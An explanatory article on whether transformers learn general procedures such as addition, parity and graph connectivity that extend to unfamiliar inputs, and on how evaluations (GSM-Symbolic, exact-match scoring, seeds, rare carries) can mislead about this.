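# Do transformers learn algorithms that survive unfamiliar inputs, and how plausible outputs hide it when they do not

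## What does it mean for a transformer to have learned an algorithm?

A transformer is a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Nearly all large language models are transformers, including the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An algorithm is a fixed method, such as long addition, that gives the exact answer to every problem of its kind. Developers train a transformer on examples of addition instead of programming the method into it. They adjust its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs match the examples. The trained network may add correctly, but correct sums alone do not show which computation produced them or whether it would work on numbers longer than any in the training data.

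### How a transformer produces an answer

A separate program called a tokenizer first cuts the input text into tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a single digit or a short run of digits. The network replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and everything it does after that is arithmetic on those vectors.

The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention step and a feed-forward step. Attention moves information between positions. For each token, the network computes how much weight to put on that token and on each one before it, then mixes in a weighted average of their vectors. The feed-forward step transforms each vector on its own. Attention by itself takes little account of order, which is a problem because numbers such as 12 and 21 differ only in the order of their digits. Most transformers therefore use a positional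 encoding, a signal that marks each token's position in the sequence.

One run through the stack, called a forward pass, gives every token in the network's vocabulary a probability of coming next. The surrounding software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so an answer of fifty tokens takes fifty passes.

### Two models that add

In an algorithmic task, a fixed rule gives the exact answer for inputs of every size. Addition is one example, and another is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Training data can cover only part of such a task. The range and mix of inputs they come from is called the training distribution, and any input from outside it is out-of-distribution.

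Imagine two models whose training data contain only sums of two three-digit numbers. The 900 three-digit numbers form 810,000 ordered pairs. Model A stores the sum of every pair in a table and looks up the answer. Model B adds the units digits, writes down the last digit of the result, carries any 1, and repeats this for each column to the left until none remain. Both models get every three-digit sum right.

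Model A and Model B give identical outputs for all 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, so no test within that range can tell them apart. Given 4,726 + 1,385, Model B works through one more column and outputs 6,111. Model A has no row for this sum in its table, but a network still outputs something, perhaps 5,111, which has the right number of digits and the right last three digits.

Model A uses a shortcut, a computation that is correct on the training distribution but not across the whole domain of the task, while model B uses a procedure, a computation that is correct across the whole domain. The four-digit test reveals model A's shortcut, but it doesn't prove that model B has a procedure, because a model with a second table for four-digit sums would also pass and then fail at five digits. Success at a new size rules out only the shortcuts that fail at that size.

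*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Shape, location and even the number of white pixels would all have worked on the original layout, so no further test on that layout could have shown which one the network was using.

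A trained transformer can behave much like model A without storing any table. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to work out which points in a network of 20 are linked by some path. They trained the models on random graphs in which each pair of points had an 8% chance of a direct link. The models were almost perfect on new random graphs, where a graph counted as correct only if the model got every pair right. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate chains of ten points, which were the same size as the training graphs but structured differently. According to the researchers' analysis of a simplified transformer, the shortcut was to count each point's direct links. In a random graph, two points with many direct links usually belong to the same connected group. The count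 doesn't help with two chains, because every point except the ends of the chains has the same number of links.

### A procedure need not be the schoolbook one

Model B carries digits the way children learn to, but the definition of a procedure does not require this. A network could add all the columns at once and handle the carries afterwards. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that a giant table of memorised sums would not count as competence because it would not help with new cases. A general method would count, they argue, even if no human adds that way. They call the assumption that only humanlike methods count "mechanistic chauvinism".

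Parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, shows that a correct method can be very different from the obvious one. A person would probably go through the string and flip between "even" and "odd" at each 1. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, point out that a single transformer layer can instead use attention to count all the 1s in parallel and the feed-forward step to check whether the count is odd. They confusingly call this a shortcut, meaning a correct computation that needs far fewer layers than the task has steps. But the shortcuts that their trained networks learned did poorly on sequence lengths that were not in the training data.

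The "every size" requirement also needs some slack. A fixed network has finite memory and numerical precision, so any method it implements will fail at some length. A person who adds flawlessly will likewise lose track of a 400-digit sum without paper. When a network fails, we therefore need to determine whether it ran out of memory or precision, or lacked a general rule. Millière and Rathkopf similarly caution that a failed test does not show that a capacity is absent. They cite a network trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 is 2) that had already formed a general circuit for the task while memorised answers still interfered with it and lowered its test results.

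### Right answers, valid traces, faithful traces and working procedures

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Taking a tidy trace and a right answer as good evidence of a procedure means accepting several separate claims, some of which can be true while others are false. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines two of them. A trace is valid when each step is correct under the rules of the problem and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. It is faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer.

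Take 47 + 38 and three invented models, all of which answer 85.

Suppose a transformer adding 47 and 38 writes that 7 plus 8 is 14, puts down 5, carries 1, adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8, and concludes 85. The answer is right, but the trace is invalid because 7 plus 8 is 15, and 14 would mean putting down 4. Researchers have found real cases of this.

The next model writes the same lines with 15 in the correct place, so the trace is valid. But the network could have retrieved 85 from memory before it wrote anything, in which case the lines played no part in the result. Nwadike and colleagues describe a simple check for this, which is to change a step that should affect the answer and see whether the answer changes. If we change "put down 5" to "put down 6" and let the model continue, a network that had retrieved 85 would still answer 85, while one that relied on that line would answer 86.

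The last model writes the same valid lines and does rely on them, so the edit changes its answer to 86, as it should. But it carries a 1 only out of the units column, and in the leftmost column it writes down the whole total. This rule gives the right answer for every two-digit sum but fails on some longer ones. Given 267 + 385, the model gets 12 in the units, writes 2 and carries 1. It then gets 15 in the tens, writes 5 and drops the carry, which leaves 552 instead of 652. The trace for 47 + 38 accurately recorded the model's computation, but that computation was a shortcut.

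A model can also have a working procedure without writing a trace. Model B could do all its carrying inside the network and write only the sum. A trace can be faithful but invalid if the model actually relied on a wrong step.

### Fixed depth, written steps and loops

Written steps can also extend what a transformer can compute, because a single pass goes through the same number of layers whether the problem is easy or hard. Developers fix that number when they design the network. One of the smaller Llama models has 32 layers, and a large one has 80.

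Suppose a transformer must follow five cups through a list of swaps. This is an example of state tracking, which means working out the final state of a system after a sequence of updates. If each layer applies one swap, a 32-layer network can handle only 32 swaps. A network can handle more by merging neighbouring swaps in pairs, all pairs at once, then merging the results in pairs, and so on, which combines 1,000 swaps in ten rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that transformers can do this for any system with a finite number of states, with a depth that grows only as the logarithm of the sequence length. They also showed that, for rearrangements of five objects, no fixed number of layers is enough at every length unless the network becomes impractically wide or two classes of problem that complexity theorists believe to be distinct are the same. Extra width helps mainly by letting the network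 act as a lookup table, like model A. As Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) note in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, a lookup table can replace any function, but its size grows exponentially with the length of the input.

The limit may be low or very high. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculate that 32 layers are enough to handle any finite-state problem on strings of up to 107 symbols, and that 80 layers are enough for about 440,000. These figures describe what some setting of the weights could achieve, but training may settle on something else, as it did with the two chains of ten points. Ye and colleagues prove that each layer of their simplified transformer can triple the distance over which it traces a path. Two layers can therefore reach nine links, the length of a ten-point chain, so the network was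 deep enough. They attribute the failure to the training data, in which too many random graphs contained paths longer than nine links. The path-tracing method could not succeed on those graphs, and training rewarded counting direct links instead. When they left such graphs out of the training data, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the path-tracing method.

Writing out intermediate steps gets a transformer around the depth limit. Within a pass, results move only from earlier layers to later ones, but each token the model writes enters the next pass at the first layer. A model that writes down the order of the cups after every swap therefore needs only enough layers for one swap, and a list of 1,000 swaps takes more tokens but no more layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind calculated that in the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, the longest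 unbroken chain of elementary operations between one token and the next is at most 11,662 at the maximum text length. Doubling the length of the text adds just 20 operations.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that writing out intermediate steps greatly raised accuracy on tasks that must be done step by step, including chains of rearrangements. The gain was largest in networks with few layers. It also depends on how many steps the model may write. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a number of steps proportional to the length of the input is enough to simulate any finite-state machine, while a number that grows only logarithmically adds little to what a transformer can compute.

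The alternative is to run the same layers more than once before producing any token. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) defines a looped transformer as one that gets part or all of its depth by feeding the output of a block of layers back into the same block, with the same weights, for as many rounds as the design allows. The network can then use more rounds for longer problems without being larger.

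Looping allows a transformer to carry out a step-by-step procedure, but the model still has to learn one in training. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained two kinds of looped transformer to apply long chains of operations, using inputs of at most 12 tokens. On a task that involved following relations from one entity to the next, both kinds extended the computation to inputs of 15 tokens, and in one of them the researchers could read off the correct intermediate result after every round. At greater lengths the internal signals decayed, and errors accumulated because the networks corrected few of them. Some correct answers on longer inputs also came without a full set of intermediate results inside the network. This can happen when one operation in the chain sends every state to the same state, because the operations before it then have no effect on the answer.

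## How is performance outside the training range measured?

Liang, Jin and Pan set the 12-token training limit themselves, so they knew that their looped transformers had gone beyond it. Any claim about out-of-distribution performance depends on knowing such a limit, as well as on what the tester changes, how they score the answers and which inputs they happen to sample.

### Ways to make an input unfamiliar

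A tester can change at least five things:

- The length of the input. After training on sums of three-digit numbers, ask for a sum of ten-digit numbers.
- The number of dependent steps. After training on word problems in which each answer takes up to four calculations, ask one that takes eight.
- The combination of steps. After training on reversing words and on capitalising words, ask the model to reverse a word and then capitalise it.
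- The wording or format. After training on "47 + 38", ask for "forty-seven plus thirty-eight". Format still affects current models, as the StateBench results described later show.
- The quantity asked for. After training on where a ball ends up following a list of swaps, ask where it was halfway through.

These changes tend to occur together. For example, longer numbers involve more carries, so a model may fail on them because of the length or the extra steps. Sun (2025), in *An empirical study on the limitation of Transformers in program trace generation*, avoided this by changing one thing at a time. The model had to write out each step a short computer program takes when it runs. Each step was trivial, such as adding 1 to a variable. The training programs had 5 to 40 lines, up to 10 variables, input lists of 5 to 10 numbers and traces of up to 103 steps.

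Sun's baseline network, which had no positional encoding, got 99% of traces entirely right on new programs near the upper end of the training range. It got 94% right when the programs had more variables than in training and 90% when the lists were longer. Accuracy fell to 47% on programs of 41 to 60 lines and 14% on traces of 172 to 300 steps. An average over these tests would have hidden how much accuracy depended on the kind of change.

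The test on longer programs worked only after Sun changed the training data. Each line had a number, so a 60-line program contained line numbers that the networks had never seen in training, and they got every one of these programs wrong. This didn't show whether they could follow a longer program, because they had had no chance to learn what the new numbers meant. Sun then started the numbering of half the training programs at a random point, so that training included the higher numbers.

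### When the training data are secret

Outsiders can't measure performance outside the training range for most commercial models, because developers rarely disclose enough about the training data. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish two ways in which the data can spoil a test. In test-data contamination, the training data contain the test questions or near copies of them. In task contamination, they contain many other questions of the same type, so a problem meant to be new may closely resemble ones the model was trained on.

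Random problems are unlikely to have appeared in the training data, but they may still be within the training range. There are about 10<sup>80</sup> pairs of 40-digit numbers, so a randomly chosen pair is almost certainly new to the model, but the model may have trained on millions of other 40-digit sums. A tester can show that a commercial model gets worse as the numbers get longer, but not that the decline begins where the training data end. If the model does well at 40 digits, that may also be because its training included numbers of that length.

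### GSM-Symbolic

Researchers can create new questions by varying old ones. GSM8K is a popular collection of about 8,500 school maths problems, which may have ended up in the training data of many models. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates by replacing the names and numbers with blanks. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 questions that needed the same reasoning as the originals.

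Most of the 25 models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested did somewhat worse on the new versions. Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% to 82%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o stayed at 95%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers took this as a sign that models try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning.

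This evidence was weaker than it looked because the original scores came from only 100 questions. A score of 88 out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 80% to 93%. A statistical critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models, and one of the other four did better on the new questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues found most of the drops significant using a different test, but they accept that the drops are not significant under the critics' assumptions.

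The new questions also used larger numbers, which made them harder in a way that has little to do with reasoning. One original question involved 62 toys, but its template allowed only totals from 100 to 500. The ICLR Blogposts critique estimated that, for this template, the larger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy by 4.5 points. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that numbers were larger across the whole set. They retested 20 of the open models and found significant changes in eight. When they accounted for the larger numbers, the effect disappeared in four of the eight. For two models, they found no better explanation than reliance on patterns from the training data.

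Mirzadeh and colleagues found much bigger drops when they added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one question, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are "a bit smaller than average". Two models subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. With clauses like this, accuracy fell from 95% to 63% for GPT-4o and from 93% to 77% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The critics agreed that these drops were significant.

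*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeats this test on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where the original team worked, had not released the questions, so Opus generated 945 new ones. The models' accuracy again fell sharply. But many of the added clauses were ambiguous, such as one that gave a second price for the same item. GPT-5.5 checked every question and judged the added clause irrelevant in only 117. On those questions, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

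GPT-4o also recovered on the filtered questions, so the improvement did not come from newer models. Ambiguous questions may therefore explain much of the 2024 result, though nobody can check this without the original set. But the new sample of 117 questions could easily miss a small drop, and because the filter was a language model, it may have removed the clauses that most mislead language models. The kiwi question is also hard to call ambiguous, since a kiwi's size doesn't affect the count.

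### Scoring the answers

The strictest common score is exact match, which counts an output as right only if all of it is right. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) tested small transformers on 100-digit sums after training them on shorter ones. Excluding two training runs with almost no correct answers, more than 90% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit. Such an answer scores 0 by exact match and about 99% digit by digit. Partial credit can help show how a model fails, as in the letter-cipher experiments described later, but it can also make a model that never gets a whole answer right look nearly perfect.

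Some tasks are easy to get right by luck. If *a* is the measured accuracy and *b* is the accuracy that guessing would achieve, the corrected score is

(*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

The corrected score is 0 for a model that does no better than guessing and 1 for a perfect one. In parity, where the answer is either "odd" or "even", a coin flip is right half the time, so an accuracy of 55% becomes (0.55 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.1. The value of *b*, the accuracy achievable by guessing, depends on the test set. If 80% of the strings are odd, a model can score 80% by always answering "odd", so an accuracy of 90% becomes only 0.5. For long sums, *b* is practically zero, so the correction makes almost no difference.

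For tasks with many steps, we also need to know how errors add up. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability *q*, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the answer. Its accuracy on a task of *n* steps is then *q*<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives the length at which success falls to *s*:

*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*q*).

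Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this the horizon length. A small difference in *q* has a large effect on it:

| Reliability per step (*q*) | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

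These two models would score 99% and 99.9% on a test of single steps, but the second can handle tasks ten times as long. A low score on a long task therefore doesn't by itself show that a model lacks the right method, because the model may use the right method with occasional errors.

Real models don't fully fit the formula. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but their accuracy per step fell as the task went on. One cause was their own earlier mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the conversation, the models made more new errors. Models trained to write out long reasoning before answering did not have this problem.

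The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, and Claude 4 Sonnet came second with 432. By the formula, 80% accuracy over 2,176 steps implies roughly one error per 10,000 steps. These results date from September 2025, and newer models have since replaced both.

The formula also predicts how accuracy should fall on longer traces if the error rate per step stays the same. Sun's baseline network got 99% of traces right when they had 90 to 103 steps, or about one error in 10,000 steps. At that rate, it should have got about 97% right on traces of 172 to 300 steps. It got 14%, so its steps must have become much less reliable outside the training range. Another network, which differed only in how its attention handled position, got 98% right within the training range and 93.5% on the longer traces, where the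 formula predicts about 96%. The original error rate therefore explains about half of the second network's decline but almost none of the baseline's.

### Random tests miss rare inputs

A model can also fail within the training range if the inputs it can't handle are rare. When adding numbers, for example, the hard inputs are often those where a carry passes through many columns. A column whose digits sum to 9 produces a carry only if it receives one, so a row of such columns can pass a carry from one end to the other. In 445 + 555, the carry from the units passes through two of these columns to give 1,000.

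*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) trained a one-layer transformer on five-digit sums. The model did well overall and could handle short carries, as in 45 + 55, but was unreliable on longer ones, as in 445 + 555. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports 99% accuracy for the one-layer design. That figure is high because long carries are rare in random sums.

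Long runs of columns whose digits sum to 9 are rare in random addition problems. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 sum to 9, so any given column has a 0.1 probability of doing so. Six columns in a row, starting at a given place, all do so with probability 0.1<sup>6</sup>, or one in a million. A 40-digit sum has 35 places where a run of six could start, so only about one sum in 30,000 contains a run that long. A test of 1,000 random 40-digit sums has about a 3% chance of including even one such run, and in about half of those runs, no carry arrives to be passed along. A model that fails every time a carry has to travel through six columns, but makes no other errors, would almost certainly get all 1,000 sums right.

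The same thing happens when a model compares two numbers. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, point out that random four-digit numbers rarely share their first digits, so a random sample contains few close comparisons. Only one random pair in 9,000 is identical, so a model that never answered "equal" could still score 99.99%. Zhao and colleagues instead built a balanced set from five groups of equal size, in which the paired numbers shared at least their first zero, one, two, three or four digits. One-fifth of the pairs were identical, so the same model could score no more than 80% on a test with this mix.

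Researchers can build sums with long carries in the same way. Quirke and colleagues altered numbers in their training data so that more columns summed to 9. Most of their two- and three-layer models then made fewer than ten errors in a million test questions. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a multiplication model whose training data included many examples of each number of carries from zero to seven. But adding hard cases to the training data makes them familiar, so a model that gets them right has not shown that it can handle an unfamiliar kind of input.

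Testers can't always predict which inputs will be hard. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), almost all the failures on 20-digit sums involved at least three carries, two of them in consecutive columns. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, which used different transformers, found no significant difference between errors with and without a carry. Testers should therefore try several kinds of inputs that might be hard and report the results for each.

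### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a model passes all *n* trials in a test. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of passing them all is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. After 1,000 correct sums, for example, the failure rate is probably below 0.3%.

This applies only to the kind of input the tester sampled. A model that failed on every run of six columns summing to 9 would get about 0.003% of random 40-digit sums wrong, a hundredth of the failure rate the test could rule out. A much better test for this weakness would use 300 sums that each contain such a run with a carry entering it. If the model got all of them right, its failure rate on that kind of sum would probably be below 1%. It might still fail on some other kind that nobody thought to include, which is one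 reason to use the tests beyond accuracy described in a later section.

The rule also assumes independent trials, but fifty versions of one word problem are not independent, because a model that misunderstands the problem may get all fifty wrong. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* accounts for this by treating the 100 templates, rather than the 1,000 questions made from them, as the independent units when calculating the margin of error.

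### Seeds, best results and averages

Researchers need to train more than one network to support a claim about a training method. Training starts from random weights and goes through the examples in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. Networks that differ only in their seed can perform equally well on familiar inputs but very differently on unfamiliar ones. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) reports that transformers trained on a simple memory task sometimes succeeded outside the training range, "but erratically", with accuracy varying from seed to seed.

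Sun trained every design with ten seeds and reported the spread. One design averaged 100% within the training range, with no measurable variation. On longer lists it averaged 58%, with a standard error of 8.1 points. That implies a standard deviation of about 26 points, so some of the networks must have done far better than others. Training only one network could therefore have made the design look much better or worse than its average.

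Reporting only the best result has a similar effect. If one training run in ten generalises well, a researcher who tries 20 combinations of settings and seeds has an 88% chance of finding at least one success. That success shows that a transformer of this kind can learn the task, but not that it usually does. Readers need to know how many runs there were and how the others turned out.

Averages over easy and hard questions can be just as misleading. Mirzadeh and colleagues made easier and harder versions of their word problems by removing or adding clauses. Google's Gemma2-9b-it got 84% right with one clause removed, 79% on the standard version, 68% with one clause added and 42% with two. Its average of 68% hides the fact that it failed most of the hardest questions. Some decline is unsurprising, because extra clauses usually add arithmetic and so more chances for error. But o1-preview scored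 between 92% and 96% on all four versions, so a stronger model could handle the harder questions.

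## Which procedures do small transformers learn well enough to handle longer inputs?

Small transformers suit this question because researchers train them from scratch and know exactly which inputs the training data covered. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained more than 13,000 of them on simple tasks and compared the results with seven theories of what transformers can do. The theories conflict on most of the tasks, including two that look almost the same, parity (whether the number of 1s is odd) and majority (whether at least half of the symbols are 1s). A network could do both by counting the 1s, but small transformers learn majority and fail at parity.

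### Circuits, counting programs and sensitivity

Several theories compare a transformer to a circuit of logic gates. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the circuit's number of layers must also be fixed, although it can use more gates per layer for longer inputs. With only AND, OR and NOT gates, such circuits can solve a class of problems called AC<sup>0</sup>, which includes neither majority nor parity. Adding threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1, extends this to a larger class called TC<sup>0</sup>. Majority needs one threshold gate, and parity needs two layers of them.

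Theorists have proved that TC<sup>0</sup> circuits can simulate a single pass of a transformer, so no transformer can solve a problem outside TC<sup>0</sup> in one pass. The proof doesn't show that transformers can simulate every TC<sup>0</sup> circuit, so a problem inside TC<sup>0</sup> may still be too hard for a transformer.

C-RASP is a small programming language that moves information between positions only by counting how many tokens so far meet some condition. A program can then compare these counts. Any C-RASP program can be turned into a transformer, so writing one for a task proves that some transformer can do it. For majority, the program counts the 1s and the 0s and compares them. Parity has no C-RASP program, because comparing counts can't determine whether a count is odd.

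The idea of using C-RASP to explain how transformers handle longer inputs came from the RASP-L conjecture of 2023. According to *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025), the conjecture is that a transformer will extend a task to longer inputs if the task has a short program in RASP-L, a language related to C-RASP.

Chen and colleagues asked how long training inputs must be to determine the correct rule. They imagined a learner with unlimited computing power that sees every string up to some length and picks the simplest rule that fits. If the true rule is a machine with *c* states, strings of up to 2*c* − 2 symbols are enough. A machine for parity needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", so this learner would need strings of up to two symbols. Real transformers fail at parity even after seeing far longer strings, so their failure can't be due to a lack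 of information in the training data.

One theory about training uses a task's average sensitivity, which is the number of single-symbol changes that would change the correct answer, averaged over all strings of a given length. In parity, changing any symbol changes the answer, so a string of *n* symbols has a sensitivity of *n*.

For majority, suppose *n* is odd. Changing one symbol matters only if the other *n* − 1 symbols are evenly split between 0s and 1s, which happens in a random string with a probability of about √(2/(π*n*)). There are *n* symbols to change, so the average sensitivity is about

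*n* × √(2/(π*n*)) = √(2*n*/π).

For a string of 101 symbols, the average sensitivity of majority is about 8, compared with 101 for parity. Making the string four times as long doubles majority's sensitivity but quadruples parity's.

Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin showed in 2024 that if a task's answer is very sensitive to the input, a transformer that solves the task is very sensitive to its weights, so slightly different weights give wrong answers. Training adjusts the weights in small steps based on whether the outputs improve, so it is unlikely to find a solution when nearby weights do no better than guessing. The theory therefore predicts that transformers will fail to learn tasks whose sensitivity grows in proportion to input length.

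### Which tasks extended

Altabaa and colleagues trained each network on 8,192 examples with lengths from 8 to 32, then tested it on lengths up to 256. They combined three network sizes, from two to eight layers, with nine ways of handling position. They trained each of the 27 configurations with five seeds, for a total of 135 networks per task. A task passed if at least one network scored above 90% at every tested length, after correction for guessing. In a separate experiment, they trained and tested four-layer networks at the same length to see whether the networks could learn the task at all.

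| Task | TC<sup>0</sup> | C-RASP | Sensitivity | Learned at a fixed length? | Extended from 32 to 256? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Easy | Easy | Easy | Yes | Yes |
| Parity | Easy | Hard | Hard | No | No |
| One-hop lookup | Easy | Hard | Not applicable | Yes | Yes |
| Two-hop lookup | Easy | Hard | Not applicable | No | No |
| Matching brackets, at most four deep | Easy | Easy | Not applicable | Yes | No |
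| Binary addition | Easy | Hard | Easy | No | No |

In one-hop lookup, the network takes the last symbol, finds the most recent earlier place where it occurred and returns the symbol that came next. For "c a b d a", it returns "b". Five of the 27 configurations extended this to 256 symbols. Even at a fixed length, networks managed two lookups in a row only on strings of eight symbols, and they never managed three.

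The networks trained on parity could not fit even their training data. There are only 256 strings of eight symbols, and each network saw every one of them about 2,000 times. Yet the five networks trained on the most examples got only 50% to 59% of those examples right, barely better than guessing. They had neither learned a shortcut nor memorised the 256 answers. Networks did learn the parity of two fixed positions in a string, a function whose sensitivity is 2 at any length, and some extended it to longer strings.

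In the bracket task, the network had to identify which brackets could legally come next at every point in a string. It learned this at every length when trained at that length, but no configuration trained on shorter strings worked at length 256. Addition failed at shorter lengths, with networks learning to add only short binary numbers. Their accuracy on longer numbers rose with more training data and varied widely between seeds.

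The standard for passing was lenient, requiring only one success in 135 attempts. For example, when Altabaa and colleagues removed the limit on how deeply brackets could nest, only one network handled longer inputs in the version with one type of bracket. A failure is therefore stronger evidence than a pass, but it applies only to this training recipe, and other researchers have had more success with addition.

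### Pretrained models did not follow the same pattern

Altabaa and colleagues also gave the tasks to five pretrained models: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Stronger models have since come out. With reasoning turned off, the models reliably handled only two kinds of task at 128 symbols or points: checking whether every symbol is a 1, and checking whether a list of links contains a particular link. The tiny networks had failed to learn the link task. As strings got longer, the pretrained models failed at majority, which tiny networks had learned.

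GPT-5 did much better when it could write out intermediate steps, solving most of the tasks at every tested length. It still failed on brackets, addition and checking whether three given positions all contain a 1. The researchers think the bracket failures came from the awkward answer format, which required a list of legal symbols for every point in the string. On the addition task, between 3% and 25% of responses ran out of tokens, depending on the format, but excluding them did not turn any fail into a pass.

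### No theory explains the results

The next table shows how often each theory predicted the right outcome. The last row gives the score for simply predicting failure every time.

| Theory | Main idea | Learned at a fixed length | Extended to 256 | Pretrained models, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | Programs that count | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| Star-free | Attention that picks one position at a time, going left to right | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
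| AC<sup>0</sup> | Circuits without threshold gates | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| BAPO | Little information can pass from the start of the input to the end | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC<sup>0</sup> | Circuits with threshold gates | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| MPC | Many computers exchanging messages for a few rounds | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | Small changes to the input change the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
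| Always predict failure | | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

C-RASP did best among the theories that cover every task, and it was the only one of them to beat the last row on longer inputs. Sensitivity also did well on longer inputs, getting only addition wrong, but it applies to few tasks. On pretrained models, no theory came close to the last row.

Altabaa and colleagues conclude that none of the seven theories explains the overall pattern. Each makes wrong predictions where it leaves out something that real transformers do. Theories in which attention selects a single position predict that majority is hard, but real attention can average over the whole string. C-RASP can average but cannot efficiently look something up by its content, so it wrongly predicts that one-hop lookup is hard. The researchers proved that a C-RASP program for a simple lookup task must grow exponentially with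 the length of the search key, whereas a single attention head can do it with a width proportional to that length.

Parity can't be expressed in C-RASP or AC<sup>0</sup>, so both correctly predict that it is hard, but for the wrong reason. Limited expressiveness can't explain why a network fails to fit 256 short strings, because a lookup table could fit them. The actual cause is a failure of training, which sensitivity comes closer to explaining.

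### When the network cannot express the procedure

Some failures come from the design of the network. In the graph task described earlier, each extra layer lets the simplified transformer of Ye and colleagues trace paths three times as long. With *L* layers, it can handle any graph with a diameter of at most 3<sup>*L*</sup>. A graph's diameter is the largest number of links needed to get from any point to any other point it can reach. Ye and colleagues also proved that, with non-negative weights, an *L*-layer model cannot handle every graph with a diameter of 3<sup>*L*</sup> + 1.

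The trained networks closely matched this limit. Two-layer networks were at least 99% accurate only on pairs of points up to 9 links apart, and three-layer networks only on pairs up to 27 links apart. No amount of training on longer paths would remove the limit.

This limit explains why the mix of training graphs decided which method the networks learned, as described earlier. Ye and colleagues showed that the weights of their simplified transformer split into a part that traces paths and a part that relies on how many direct links each point has. Training on graphs within the limit strengthens the path-tracing part and weakens the link-counting part, but too many graphs beyond the limit strengthen the link-counting part.

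This account may be incomplete for standard transformers. The researchers also added layers without changing the training graphs, and the networks still failed on the two separate chains. By the 3<sup>*L*</sup> rule, three layers should be enough to trace any path in a graph of 20 points, so those networks should have learned to trace paths.

### When training does not find it

A small transformer can fail at a task well within its abilities. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers to check whether a list contains a particular link, and the networks failed when the feedback covered only the final answer. When the researchers put the question before the list and labelled every link as a match or not, the same kind of network learned the task at nearly every length, and one configuration extended it from 32 points to 256.

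Transformers trained on the same task can also learn different solutions that work equally well at the training length. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained identical two-layer transformers to sort 16 different whole numbers. The networks received the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. All of them learned to sort 16 numbers perfectly, but when the researchers removed the second attention layer, some still sorted perfectly while the rest got almost nothing right. Only the networks that needed both layers could also sort much longer lists almost perfectly.

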